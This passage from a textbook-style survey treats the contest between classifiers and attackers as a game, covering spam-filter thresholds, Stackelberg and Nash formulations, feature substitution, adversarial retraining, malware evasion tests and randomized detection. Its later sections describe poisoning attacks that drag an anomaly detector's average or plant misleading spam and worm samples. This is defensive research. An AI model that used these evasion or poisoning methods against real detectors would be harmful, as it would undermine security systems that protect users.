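The threshold of 4 works only if the provider sticks to it. Suppose the provider adjusts its filter every week to the latest spam. At a threshold of 4, the spammer sends his messages unchanged, so all the spam scores 6. A threshold of 6 would catch the same spam with a tenth of the false positives, so the provider raises the threshold to 6. The spammer then cuts his score to just below 6, the provider lowers the threshold to catch him, and this continues until they are back at 4. As in the inspection game, no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium.

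Brückner and Scheffer showed in 2009 that a game in which both sides choose at the same time, which they call a static prediction game, has exactly one Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. Both players' losses must be smooth, and one must rise while the other falls as the classifier's score rises. The threshold example doesn't meet these conditions because the spammer's gain jumps from nothing to V at the threshold.

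Uniqueness matters because players in a game with two equilibria have no way to agree on one. The provider might play its part of the first while the spammer plays his part of the second, and Brückner and Scheffer warn in their 2011 paper that both could then do arbitrarily badly. Even a unique equilibrium is a safe choice only if the spammer also plays his part of it and knows nothing about the filter when he writes his messages. A spammer who sends test messages learns about the filter, so Brückner and Scheffer's model makes the provider the leader.

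Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton reversed the order in a game published the same year. Kantarcioglu and Xi explain in *Adversarial Data Mining* that the attacker first chooses how to transform his attacks, and the defender then observes them and fits the best classifier. They argue that many real applications work this way. Brückner and Scheffer object that this requires the attacker to reveal how future data will change before the defender has chosen a model, which they think contradicts the point of an adversarial problem.

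Either the classifier or the attacker can realistically be the leader, depending on how quickly each side can react. A bank that sees this week's fraud and updates its model before next week's is close to being the follower. An antivirus maker is the leader if its model stays on customers' machines for weeks while malware authors test against it.

The order of play matters because it changes what the defender should optimise. A defender who moves first must choose a classifier that will still work after the attacker responds, even if it does worse on today's attacks. A defender who moves second can fit the classifier to current attacks, so the attacker has to find a disguise that will survive the update. In the threshold example, the spammer would gain nothing by cutting his score by one point if the provider could lower the threshold before his messages arrived.

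### A spam filter that expects a reply

In the game of Brückner and Scheffer (2011), one optimisation problem contains another. The provider chooses weights w to minimise

Σ aᵢ ℓ(w · x̂ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖w‖²,

where x̂ᵢ is the changed version of old message i. The senders choose these changed messages to minimise

Σ bᵢ m(w · x̂ᵢ, yᵢ) + (σ/n) Σ ½‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

Here ℓ and m are the losses of the provider and the senders, aᵢ and bᵢ measure how much message i matters to each, and n is the number of messages. The penalty ρ discourages large weights, and σ discourages large changes. If several replies suit the senders equally well, the provider plans for the one that is worst for it.

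Such two-level problems are very hard to solve in general, even when every part is linear. Brückner and Scheffer make theirs manageable by letting features take any value and by requiring the senders' loss to be smooth and convex. The senders' best reply is then

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢ w,

where τᵢ is a negative number whenever a higher score hurts the sender. Each message moves in the direction that lowers its score fastest. In the simplest version, the senders' loss is the score itself and every message matters equally, so τᵢ = −1/σ and every score falls by ‖w‖²/σ.

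This formula shows why large weights are risky. Suppose a message scores 6 and the senders' reply lowers it by 2, to 4. If the provider doubles all the weights, the original score rises to 12, but the reply now lowers it by 8, so the message still ends up at 4. It keeps only a third of its original score instead of two-thirds.

The simplest version also assumes that people who send legitimate mail change their messages as much as spammers do. Another version uses the logistic loss, log(1 + eᶻ) for a score z, which is almost flat at low scores, so people whose mail already gets through have little reason to change it. With the weakest penalty tested for changing messages, this version predicted about 15 added and 18 deleted words per spam message, but fewer than two of each per legitimate message.

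Brückner and Scheffer compared three versions of the game with four other methods on four email collections of 75,000 to 170,000 messages each. They trained every filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of each collection, repeated this 20 times with different samples, and tested the filters on all the later mail in chronological order. This gave 80 test periods for comparing any two methods. The table shows the number of periods in which the logistic version had a significantly higher or lower F1 score than another method.

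| Compared with | Logistic version better | Logistic version worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) | 57 | 5 |
| Game with a worst-case attacker | 48 | 9 |
| Nash equilibrium method of 2009 | 16 | 14 |

Planning for an attacker clearly helped, and planning for one with his own goals worked better than planning for the worst case. But the results don't show that the order of moves matters, since the Stackelberg and Nash methods performed almost equally. Tests on recorded spam can't show whether it does, because the spam, like the recorded malware in the labelling studies, doesn't respond to the filter being tested.

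The advantage may also be small in practice. When Brückner and Scheffer increased the number of training messages from 50 to 3,200, the gap between the game-based and ordinary filters shrank, while the games took much longer to compute. Email providers have far more than 3,200 messages. On the collection that covered only about three months, most methods performed about equally well, which Brückner and Scheffer attribute to spam having too little time to change.

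### Choosing features that are hard to change

Before any of these games begins, the defender chooses which features to measure. Kantarcioglu and Xi stress that this lets the defender set the rules even when the attacker moves first. They recommend judging features by how well the classifier performs at equilibrium, after both sides have adapted.

In the example, a defender can measure only one of three features. Each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 1 for harmless objects and higher for attacks. Attacks and harmless objects are equally common. An attack that gets through is worth 1 to the attacker, minus a penalty for each unit by which he has changed the feature. If he changes nothing, the error rates follow directly from the distributions.

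| Feature | Mean for attacks | Penalty per unit of change | Error if attacks don't change | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The third feature looks best on past data but is the worst at equilibrium, because the attacker can change it without penalty. The penalty for changing the first is so high that its error stays the same, but it separates the classes less well to begin with. The second is the best choice. The errors of the second and third both stay well below 50%, partly because the attacker in this example can only multiply the feature by a constant, which never makes attacks look exactly like harmless objects.

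To find the equilibrium, Kantarcioglu and Xi's program tries one transformation after another. For each one, it retrains the classifier on the transformed attacks and estimates the attacker's profit, then moves towards more profitable transformations. It has to repeat this search for every set of features the defender is considering, so with many features it can only add or remove them one at a time.

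Penalties like these exist because disguises often reduce the value of an attack. Kantarcioglu and Xi mention an intruder who copies sensitive data slowly to avoid attention. Slower copying is harder to detect, but the intruder steals less data in the same amount of time.

A feature that looks costly to change may have a cheap substitute. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, start from the usual way to measure an attacker's cost, which adds up the changes to each feature:

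c(x′, x) = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the importance of feature i to the attacker. By this measure, replacing "money" with "cash" in a message counts as two changes, the loss of one word and the gain of another. For the spammer, the two words do the same job. Li and Vorobeychik therefore group features that can replace each other, and let the attacker swap within a group for free. Misspellings such as "claerance" for "clearance" belong in the same group as the original word. They give a similar example for malicious scripts, which can copy a file with more than one Unix command.

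Substitutes matter most when a classifier uses few features. Designers often remove less informative features to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. But if a filter checks for "money" and has dropped "cash" as uninformative, a spammer can evade it by writing "cash" instead. In simulated attacks on four kinds of classifier trained on emails from the energy company Enron, Li and Vorobeychik found that the best number of features was usually higher when the spammer tried to evade the classifier than when the spammer did not.

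The first remedy is to replace each group with a single feature that records whether any word in the group appears. On the Enron emails, this often beat the filters of Brückner and Scheffer, but it did poorly on a second collection. The second remedy solves a Stackelberg game in which each malicious message has its own attacker, who can send only a limited number of test messages and make a limited number of changes. This method did better than the alternatives on all three datasets. When attackers could send more test messages, it selected more features. However, the simulated attackers used the same procedure that the method assumed in training, so the comparison favoured it.

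These results are consistent if the difficulty of evading a feature depends partly on whether it has substitutes. A defender can safely rely on a few features that are hard to change and have no substitutes, but a small set of easily replaced words is a poor basis for a filter.

### Retraining on simulated evasions

Most of these games require a special training method for one type of classifier, and the exact method of Li and Vorobeychik handles only 10 to 30 features. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen proposed a simpler procedure that works with any classifier:

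1. Train the classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious example, compute the attacker's best reply to this classifier.
3. Add every reply that is not already in the training data, labelled as malicious.
4. Retrain and repeat until there is nothing new to add.

In the threshold example, the first classifier might use a threshold of 6. The loop adds a spam message that scores just below 6, the next classifier lowers its threshold to catch it, and the loop adds a message that scores slightly less. The loop ends when the threshold reaches 4 and the spammer gives up. The earlier spam messages stay in the training data, so the threshold doesn't go back up as it did for the provider that adjusted its filter every week. If false positives matter more than missed spam, training may produce a higher threshold that lets some of the simulated spam through.

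Li and colleagues proved that, when the loop stops, the final training loss is an upper bound on the lowest possible adversarial risk. The loop stops when the training data already contains the attacker's best reply to the current classifier for every malicious example, so the final training loss includes the loss on all those replies. It also includes the loss on original examples and outdated replies. Because losses are never negative, removing these extra items cannot increase the total, and what remains is the final classifier's adversarial risk. The lowest possible adversarial risk is no higher than that.

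For example, if the final training loss were 100 and the extra items contributed 30, the final classifier's risk would be 70, and the best possible risk would be 70 or less. The proof doesn't show how much less, so the final classifier could be far from the best one. It also covers only loss on the training examples, not on new messages. Removing some of the added examples to restore the original balance between malicious and harmless data would invalidate the proof.

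The more serious limitation is that the simulated replies must be the attacker's best ones. For many models of the attacker, the best reply is very hard to compute, and a real attacker might find a better one than the simulation does. Li and colleagues search by improving one randomly chosen feature at a time, restarting from many random points. They prove a weaker version of the bound that holds with high probability and allows for the chance that the search misses the best reply.

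In experiments, the retraining loop stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. On Enron emails with 30 features, retraining performed almost as well as the exact method and ran much faster. With 2,000 features, too many for the exact method, it made three types of classifier much more resistant to evasion. It never did significantly worse than ordinary training when nobody attacked, and it still worked when the simulated attacker's costs differed from the real ones. The type of classifier had a less consistent effect. Without retraining, a neural network resisted attack better than linear classifiers when features recorded how often words appeared, but worse when they recorded only whether words appeared.

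Li and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which people rewrote ten spam and phishing emails to try to get them past a filter. The participants were much less successful than the simulated attackers. Retraining a filter on a model of their behaviour made it better at catching the emails they had written. Ten emails are a small test, but the result suggests that a defender who trains only against an optimal attacker will often prepare for stronger attacks than it needs to.

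### Attacks that keep the malware working

An important objection to all these games is that the attacker changes a list of numbers that may not match any real message or program. Brückner and Scheffer let each feature take any value, so the attacker's predicted response could contain a fraction of a word. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) note that spam and malware detectors often use features that can only be 0 or 1. The problem is worse for malware because a changed program must still work, as Rosenberg and colleagues explained.

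Training against impossible attacks, like assuming too strong an attacker, may make the classifier flag more harmless files without stopping any real attack. The attacker model can also be too weak. Adding harmless content to the end of a program takes an attacker very little effort but may change many features. A model that assumes every changed feature takes effort would overestimate the difficulty of this attack and leave the classifier unprepared for it.

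A better game limits the attacker to changes that can be made to real files. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, write the condition as

x′ = x + δ, where δ ∈ S(x) and Sem(x′) = Sem(x).

S(x) is the set of changes the attacker can make to file x, and Sem(x) is what the program does when it runs. The detector minimises its average loss on the changed files, while the attacker chooses the changes most likely to make the detector misclassify them.

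An existing program called MAB-malware plays the attacker. It can add harmless content or new sections to a Windows program, rename sections, erase certificate or debugging information, and replace code with equivalent code. It learns by trial and error which changes tend to work. When a file gets past the detector, MAB-malware removes any unnecessary changes.

Jurečková and colleagues trained separate detectors for three malware families, with three versions of each. The first version was not retrained, and the second was retrained once on files that had evaded the first. For the third, they repeated attack and retraining until the attacker produced almost nothing new, keeping all the earlier evasions in the training data. This is essentially the loop of Li and colleagues with real files. The table gives the share of test malware that MAB-malware got past each detector.

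| Malware family | No retraining | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

One round of retraining stopped most of the Mokes attacks but had almost no effect on the DCRat attacks. The attacker produced 155 new evasions of the DCRat detector in each of three rounds, and then its success fell sharply. A defender who stopped after two rounds would have concluded that retraining didn't work.

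These results come from a small test, in which each detector had only 250 malicious and 250 harmless files for training, validation and testing combined. The percentages are consistent with about 50 malicious test files per family, in which case the 1.9% for Strab is one file out of 53. Jurečková and colleagues report that repeated retraining raised the average number of queries for a successful attack on Strab from 31 to 3,118, but the 3,118 would then come from a single file.

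With about 50 harmless test files, one false positive would already be a rate of 2%. The test therefore can't show whether the hardened detectors have the very low false positive rates that security teams need, and a higher false positive rate is the main drawback of preparing for an attacker. The same program, MAB-malware, carried out the attacks in training and in testing. An evasion rate of 0% means that this program failed to evade the detectors, but a different program or a person might succeed. The proof by Li and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the simulated attacker always finds the best reply.

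The detectors that were not retrained may also have been unusually easy to evade. Jurečková and colleagues chose these three families because MAB-malware had done well on them before. They cite a 2019 finding that such attacks work less well on models trained with large datasets, and a 2023 study in which the best combination of attack programs got only 15.9% of its files past leading antivirus products.

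They also describe NashAE, a 2025 detector that applies a similar idea to malware hidden in encrypted network traffic. Zhuang and colleagues, who designed it, assume that the attacker can make only changes that the traffic allows and cannot see inside the detector. NashAE combines several models and approximates a Nash equilibrium against this attacker. His limited knowledge makes him closer to the attackers defenders usually meet than the fully informed attacker studied by Jurečková and colleagues.

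## Games against attackers whose aims are unknown

In most of the evasion games so far, the defender knows how much the attacker gains from success and gives up by using each disguise. In practice, a defender usually has to guess. Suppose an email provider receives 10,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages a day, and a missed spam message does ten times as much harm as a blocked legitimate one. All the spam starts with a score of 6. A share q of it comes from spammers who gain enough from a delivery to be willing to lower the score by up to two points. The other spammers will lower it by at most half a point. The provider can't tell which kind of spammer sent a message.

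A threshold of 5.5 has a false positive rate of 1%, so it blocks 100 legitimate messages a day. It stops the weaker spammers, but the stronger ones get 100q messages through, which does as much harm as blocking 1,000q legitimate messages. The total harm is therefore equivalent to blocking 100 + 1,000q legitimate messages. A threshold of 4 stops all the spammers but blocks 5% of legitimate mail, or 500 messages. The two thresholds do equal harm at q = 0.4, and the lower one is better when stronger spammers are more common than that.

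Planning for the average spammer doesn't work, because no real spammer is average. If q = 0.4, the average spammer will remove up to 1.1 points, so a threshold of 4.9 would stop him. But that threshold blocks about 1.8% of legitimate mail and still lets the stronger spammers through, for a cost of about 580, which is worse than either of the other thresholds.

The provider could learn q from experience only while it uses the higher threshold, 5.5, because the stronger spammers' messages then reach users, who complain. At a threshold of 4, no spammer disguises their messages, so all the spam looks alike and the provider wouldn't notice if q fell to 0.1.

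Game theorists model an attacker whose aims are unknown with a Bayesian game. Each attacker has a type, which determines his payoffs, and the defender knows only the probability of each type, called the prior. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type of attacker plays a best response to the defender, and the defender plays a best response to the mixture of types. Großhans and colleagues used a regression game with a prior over the parameters of the attacker's goal. They found conditions under which the game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium, and compared the equilibrium strategy with a Nash strategy, a worst-case strategy and ordinary linear regression. Computational difficulties have limited the use of Bayesian games.

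### Mixing several filters

In 2016 Zhou and Kantarcioglu proposed a nested Stackelberg game for a learner that faces several types of attacker. Some attackers alter data heavily and others mildly, and some change harmless examples as well as malicious ones. Zhou and colleagues describe the idea in their survey, and Kantarcioglu and Xi give the formal set-up in *Adversarial Data Mining for Cyber Security*.

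The lower level deals with one type of attacker at a time, with the learner moving first and the attacker responding, as in Brückner and Scheffer's game. This produces a set of finished models. The upper level treats these models as the learner's possible actions and searches for the best probability of using each one. The attackers know these probabilities, while the learner knows only the prior over attacker types.

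The spam example has the same structure. The lower level gives a threshold of 5.5 against the weaker spammers and 4 against the stronger ones. Suppose the provider chooses between them at random for each message, using 4 with probability b. A stronger spammer who lowers his score by half a point, to just below 5.5, incurs a cost of 0.5c and gets through with probability 1 − b. A delivery is worth V = 2c to him, so his expected profit is 2c(1 − b) − 0.5c, which is zero at b = 0.75. If b is slightly higher, he leaves the message alone and the filter blocks it. The mixture then costs the provider about 0.75 × 500 + 0.25 × 100 = 400, a fifth less than a fixed threshold of 4, and deters the same spammers. It is better than a fixed 5.5 when q is above 0.3.

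In tests on synthetic and real data, the nested game defended more reliably against several types of attacker, and Zhou and colleagues call the mixed strategy "quite effective". They note that finding the best mixture in this kind of game is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In 2008, Paruchuri and colleagues published an algorithm that solves such games more efficiently than earlier methods.

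Keeping several models can also reduce costs. *Playing to Learn Better* (Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick, 2020) trains classifiers against text attacks of different strengths. The learner plays repeatedly against a simulated attacker, estimates how often each strength occurs, and picks a classifier that is strong enough without being needlessly expensive. The paper reports that the estimates converged on the attacker's real mixture and that the learner reduced costs without losing accuracy. But the method needs a realistic simulated attacker, and a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aims may not be able to build one.

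### Why thresholds on the attacker's reward are enough

The nested game starts from a given set of models, whereas *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) lets the defender use any classifier and identifies which ones are worth mixing. It assumes that the defender knows the attacker's payoff but not whether a particular user is an attacker.

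A user is an attacker with probability p. Otherwise he is a normal user, whose behaviour v follows a known distribution P(v). The attacker's payoff is his reward R(v), minus a loss c_d if the defender flags him. The defender's payoff is

−(attacker's payoff) − ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (probability of flagging a normal user),

where c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. The game is not zero-sum, because false alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker. But the attacker can't influence the false alarms, so adding their cost to his payoff would not change any of his choices. Dritsoula and colleagues can therefore solve the game as if it were zero-sum.

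With n possible behaviours there are 2ⁿ classifiers, since each behaviour can be flagged or not. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only n + 1 of them. The argument has three steps:

1. The defender's mixture of classifiers affects the payoffs only through π(v), the probability of flagging behaviour v.
2. An attacker will use several behaviours only if they are equally profitable, so R(v) − c_d π(v) must be the same for all of them. A behaviour with a higher reward must therefore carry a higher risk of detection. If no attacker uses a behaviour, flagging it only adds false alarms, so its π is zero.
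3. A random threshold on the reward can produce any π that never falls as the reward rises. The defender draws a threshold t and flags every behaviour with R(v) ≥ t.

The defender ranks behaviours by how much they would benefit an attacker. Logistic regression always draws a straight boundary, and Dritsoula and colleagues point out that this must be suboptimal if the attacker's reward doesn't have the same shape.

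As in the inspection game, a fixed choice would set off an endless cycle of responses, so the threshold has to be random. At equilibrium, the defender chooses threshold rᵢ with probability (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d, so the extra risk at each step exactly cancels the extra reward. The attacker's probabilities must make the defender equally willing to flag a behaviour or to let it pass, which gives

α(v) = ((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × P(v).

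The attacker therefore copies normal users, but only in the most rewarding part of their behaviour.

Dritsoula and colleagues illustrate this with a server that a user can access up to 100 times. The user is an attacker with probability p = 0.2, and normal users average 20 accesses. An attacker gains 1 from each access and loses c_d = 120 if caught, while the defender loses c_fa = 140 for a false alarm. Their formulas imply that the attacker makes at least 23 accesses, as about a quarter of normal users do. The defender chooses each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120 and flags nobody the remaining 36% of the time. An attacker who makes 24 accesses gains 24 but has a 1/120 chance of losing 120, so he averages 23, as he does with any higher number.

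The model assumes that the attacker keeps his reward even if the defender catches him. This suits malicious apps, which make money before a store removes them. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't suit spam, because a blocked message earns nothing. The model also requires the loss from detection to be the same for every attack.

### One number for each type of attacker

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, remove both restrictions and add several types of attacker. An attacker of type i gains Uᵢ(v) if attack v succeeds and loses Dᵢ(v) if the defender detects it. His expected payoff is (1 − π)Uᵢ − πDᵢ. To stop him from gaining more than some amount Gᵢ, the defender needs a detection probability of at least (Uᵢ − Gᵢ)/(Uᵢ + Dᵢ). The lowest probability that does this for every type is

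π(v) = the largest value of (Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ)/(Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v)) over all types i, or 0 if that is negative.

The strategy therefore depends on one number per attacker type, Gᵢ, which is the most the defender will let type i gain. A low Gᵢ limits the attacker but causes more false alarms. The defender chooses the values of Gᵢ that minimise the total expected loss under the prior. For each event, it then draws t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags the event if π(v) ≥ t.

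In the spam example, a stronger spammer who lowers his score from 6 to s gains 2c − (6 − s)c if the message arrives and loses (6 − s)c if it doesn't. To leave him no profit, the provider sets G = 0 and π = (s − 4)/2, which is equivalent to drawing a threshold uniformly at random between 4 and 6 for each message. A message that scores 5 then gets through half the time, so the spammer breaks even, and a slightly stricter rule would make every disguise a loss. If the false positive rate rises by the same factor for each point the threshold drops, as before, it averages about 2%.

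| Filter | Cost at q = 0.1 | Cost at q = 0.4 | Cost at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 5.5 | 200 | 500 | 800 |
| Fixed threshold of 4 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 for 75% of messages, 5.5 for the rest | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Random threshold between 4 and 6 | about 200 | about 200 | about 200 |

Roussillon and Loiseau tried their method on 284,807 card payments that European customers made in September 2013. They replaced the recorded frauds with a single adaptive fraudster, who gains the amount of the payment if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. The only feature they used was the amount A, so the formula becomes π = 1 − G/A. When a false alarm cost the bank 0.6% of the payment, the method flagged a €700 payment about 90% of the time, which let the fraudster gain about €70 per attempt on average. When a false alarm cost 7.4%, it flagged the payment about 10% of the time,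 and the average gain rose to about €630. No bank could block nine in ten €700 payments, and Roussillon and Loiseau present the test only as an illustration.

The main contribution is a method that makes the game practical with many features. In an artificial game with four types of attacker and 19 yes-or-no features, which allow 524,288 possible events, the method never found the exact optimum, but its results were already close to it with only 100 training examples. It can learn from so few examples because it has to learn only four numbers and doesn't need to know the distribution of normal behaviour in advance.

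The prior can also give rare attackers an advantage. In another simulated game with two types of attacker, one type could use more rewarding attacks when it made up 5% of all attackers than when it made up half, because the defender had less reason to guard against it.

Roussillon and Loiseau also describe a version that learns during use and came close to the equilibrium after about 10,000 events. It assumes that the defender finds out after each decision whether the event was an attack and, if so, which type of attacker launched it. Most security teams never get this information about the attacks they miss. The defender must also know what each type would gain from each attack, so the only real uncertainty is which type it faces.

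### The case for randomising

The argument for a random rule rests on four premises:

- The attacker can learn how the defender makes decisions.
- Any fixed rule with an acceptable number of false alarms leaves some profitable attack undetected.
- The attacker can't predict the result of an individual draw.
- Disguise or failure costs the attacker something, and he weighs this against his chance of success.

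If all four conditions hold, a randomized rule can make every attack unprofitable with fewer false alarms than a strict fixed rule, as in the spam example.

*Co-ADAM*, a paper on deceiving intruders in industrial networks, objects that real attackers don't know the defender's strategy completely. A secret fixed rule may then work well for a time. But Roussillon and Loiseau solve their game without assuming that the attacker sees the defender's strategy, and the solution is the same if he does. So in their model the defender randomises in either case.

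If the provider draws one random threshold each morning and uses it all day, a spammer can find it with a few test messages. The defender also has to penalise failed attempts. An intruder who has a 25% chance of success on each attempt and can retry without penalty has a 76% chance of getting through within five attempts. Randomising therefore suits card fraud, where the thief may lose the card after a failed attempt, better than attacks that can be repeated freely.

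### Objections to equilibrium strategies

Real attackers are not perfectly rational, and some run a script without calculating anything. Dritsoula and colleagues argue that the defender is still protected, because the equilibrium strategy minimises the greatest loss that any attacker can cause. They also cite studies in which athletes randomised in line with Nash equilibrium, probably because they had learned how often opponents made each move.

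This guarantee depends on the game being equivalent to a zero-sum game, and the spam example isn't. The random threshold works there only because spammers don't benefit from disguising their messages. If all the spammers lowered their scores by one point anyway, half of the spam would get through and the daily cost would be about 700, compared with 500 for a fixed threshold of 4. In such cases the defender relies on the attacker to work out its best move correctly.

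One solution is a safety margin. *An Extended Chemical Plant Environmental Protection Game on Addressing Uncertainties* models an inspection agency that doesn't know whether it faces a plant owner or a disgruntled employee, and uses COBRA, a solver designed for human opponents. COBRA accounts for any reply nearly as good for the attacker as his best one. In the spam example, if thresholds were drawn between 3.8 and 5.8, the stronger spammer would lose at least a tenth of the value of a delivery with any disguise. The daily cost would rise from about 200 to about 250.

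Defenders can also estimate attackers' mistakes from past attacks. In the quantal response model, a standard way to describe imperfect choices, an attacker picks option j with probability

exp(λuⱼ) / Σ exp(λuₖ),

where uⱼ is his payoff from option j and the sum covers all his options. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he approaches a best response. If one of two options is better by 1 and λ = 2, he picks it 88% of the time. The defender finds the λ that best explains recorded choices, then plans against it. Li and colleagues did something similar when they retrained a spam filter on a model of how people had rewritten emails. Such estimates need many recorded attacks, and detected attacks may not be typical of the rest. An attacker may also behave misleadingly on purpose so that the defender learns the wrong preferences.

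Zhou and colleagues warn that a defender who sticks to equilibrium play may do significantly worse than one who exploits a weak opponent's mistakes. If only 5% of the spam came from stronger spammers, a fixed threshold of 5.5 would cost 150 a day, while the equilibrium's random threshold would cost about 200. But if the stronger spammers' share then rose to 50%, the fixed threshold would cost 600. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a defender should abandon the equilibrium only when the odds are clearly in its favour. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the defender first catches attackers who follow a consistent pattern, then plays the game against the rest.

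In the server example, the defender at equilibrium flags a user who makes 100 accesses only 64% of the time, although normal users practically never make that many. Always flagging such users would catch careless attackers and cause almost no extra false alarms.

Random decisions are also hard to justify to the people they affect. If a company's invoices score 5, the filter might deliver one and block the next, and the provider could give no reason except chance. The alternative may be worse, however, since a fixed threshold of 4 would block those invoices every time. No legitimate sender is worse off under the random rule than under a fixed threshold of 4, although those scoring between 4 and 5.5 are worse off than under a fixed threshold of 5.5. The provider could instead randomise which messages an analyst checks, so that the sender notices at most a delay, but a provider with millions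 of messages would have enough analyst time to check only a few.

The most serious problem is that the defender still has to guess the payoffs. A prior helps only if it includes the attackers the defender actually faces. Suppose some spammers gain enough to justify lowering their scores by three points instead of two. They would score just under 4 and always get past the random threshold. Drawing thresholds between 3 and 6 would stop them, but the daily cost would rise from about 200 to about 440. The wider range would be worthwhile only if these spammers sent more than about a quarter of the spam.

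When Dritsoula and colleagues varied the cost of a false alarm in their server example, the attacker's payoff changed in steps, so a slightly wrong estimate of that cost often didn't affect it. Errors about which attacks are possible matter more. Kantarcioglu and Xi describe attacks on PDFrate, a detector for malicious PDF files, in which the attackers added dummy content that PDF readers skip. In all but one of the scenarios, 75% of the altered files would have passed as harmless at a threshold of 50%. Training the detector on malicious files altered to resemble the expected attacks worked only when the defenders had predicted the attack correctly.

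## Aggressive attackers who corrupt the feedback

In the games so far, the attacker changes his attacks but can't touch the defender's training data. An aggressive attacker also tries to change what the defender learns. A detector that keeps learning needs a constant supply of new events, verdicts and reports, many of which come from outsiders. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) point out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that an attacker usually can't reach an existing training database but may be able to add to it. For example, defenders often collect malware for training from public repositories and honeypots (decoy machines set up to be attacked).

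The attacker can corrupt four things:

- **Data.** He sends events that the system will learn from and leaves the labelling to others.
- **Labels.** He causes events to get the wrong label, for instance by deceiving an analyst.
- **User reports.** He marks his own spam as "not spam", or reports a competitor's mail as spam. Reports are labels too, but anyone with an account can supply them.
- **The defender's estimate of his aims.** He behaves as a different kind of attacker would, so that the defender prepares for the wrong opponent.

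### Dragging an average

Suppose a detector stores the average of 1,000 harmless points, accepts any new point within a distance r of that average, and updates the average with every point it accepts. The attacker wants to launch an attack that lies 2r from the average, so he has to move the average by r toward it. If he sent the attack now, the detector would reject it and leave the average unchanged. He therefore sends points on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack.

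The first point moves the average by r/1,001, the second by r/1,002 and so on, because each new point counts for less as the collection grows. After i points the average has moved by about r × ln(1 + i/1,000). To move it by r, the attacker needs 1,000 × (e − 1), or about 1,718, accepted points if no legitimate points arrive in the meantime.

If analysts check a random 0.1% of accepted points and recognise every poisoned one they see, the attacker goes undetected with probability 0.999¹⁷¹⁸, or about 18%. If they check 1%, the probability falls to about one in 32 million.

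Random checks are a weaker defence, and take more analyst time, than this example suggests. The organisation with a million events a day and an analyst budget of 200 could check only 0.02% of its events, even if the analysts did nothing else. The attacker would then stay unseen 71% of the time.

The detector in the example also keeps every past point, so it adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change. Most systems instead keep a window of fixed size. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved that this makes poisoning much easier. If each new point replaces an average old one, it moves the average by r/1,000 however many came before, so 1,000 points are enough. Removing a random old point gives the same result on average. In simulations, the average still moved at a steady rate when they removed the old point most similar to the new one,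 even though this might be expected to preserve variety.

Real attacks may also lie much closer to the edge. Kloft and Laskov recorded web requests at a German research institute for ten days and compared them with 20 known attacks on web servers. The attacks lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the accepted region. Against the never-forgetting detector, an attacker would need about 60 to 196 poisoned points instead of 1,718. At a checking rate of 1%, he would have a 55% chance of staying unseen for the closest attack and a 14% chance for the furthest.

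### Whether an analyst would recognise the poison

The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise poisoned points. If they recognise only one in ten of the poisoned points they check, checking 1% of points is no better than checking 0.1% with perfect recognition, and the attacker again has an 18% chance. If they recognise one in a hundred, the attacker's chance is 84%.

It is quite plausible that analysts would recognize few poisoned points, because the points are often harmless in themselves. Kloft and Laskov built theirs by joining pieces of ordinary web requests, and suggest hiding them in a part of the request that the server ignores. An analyst asked whether such a request was an attack could correctly answer no, although the requests tend to become suspiciously long. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* also studies poison made of crafted benign samples. It estimates the minimum number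 an attacker would need against three common anomaly detection methods, and compares the estimates with the number actually needed on standard datasets.

Barreno and colleagues describe an attack on a spam filter that looks only at which words a message contains. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" This first message isn't an advertisement, so a careful reader would label it harmless, and the filter would learn that the words in the advertisement are harmless too.

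Correct labels on malicious events can also mislead a detector. Barreno and colleagues describe a "red herring" attack on a system that learned signatures of computer worms. The attacker adds the same irrelevant feature to every worm he lets the defender capture. The system learns to treat the feature as essential to the worm, and the attacker then leaves it out to evade detection. In another attack, the attacker's machine scans the network so that the defender will treat it as infected, then sends traffic that resembles ordinary visits to a service. The system learns to block that service.

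So even an analyst who labels every event correctly can pass poisoned data on to the model. To catch it, the analyst would have to judge why someone sent the event. That is easier with a group of events, because hundreds of points at the same edge of the accepted region look more deliberate than one slightly unusual point. A team could also compare averages from month to month and investigate any steady movement, though ordinary drift would cause some false alarms.

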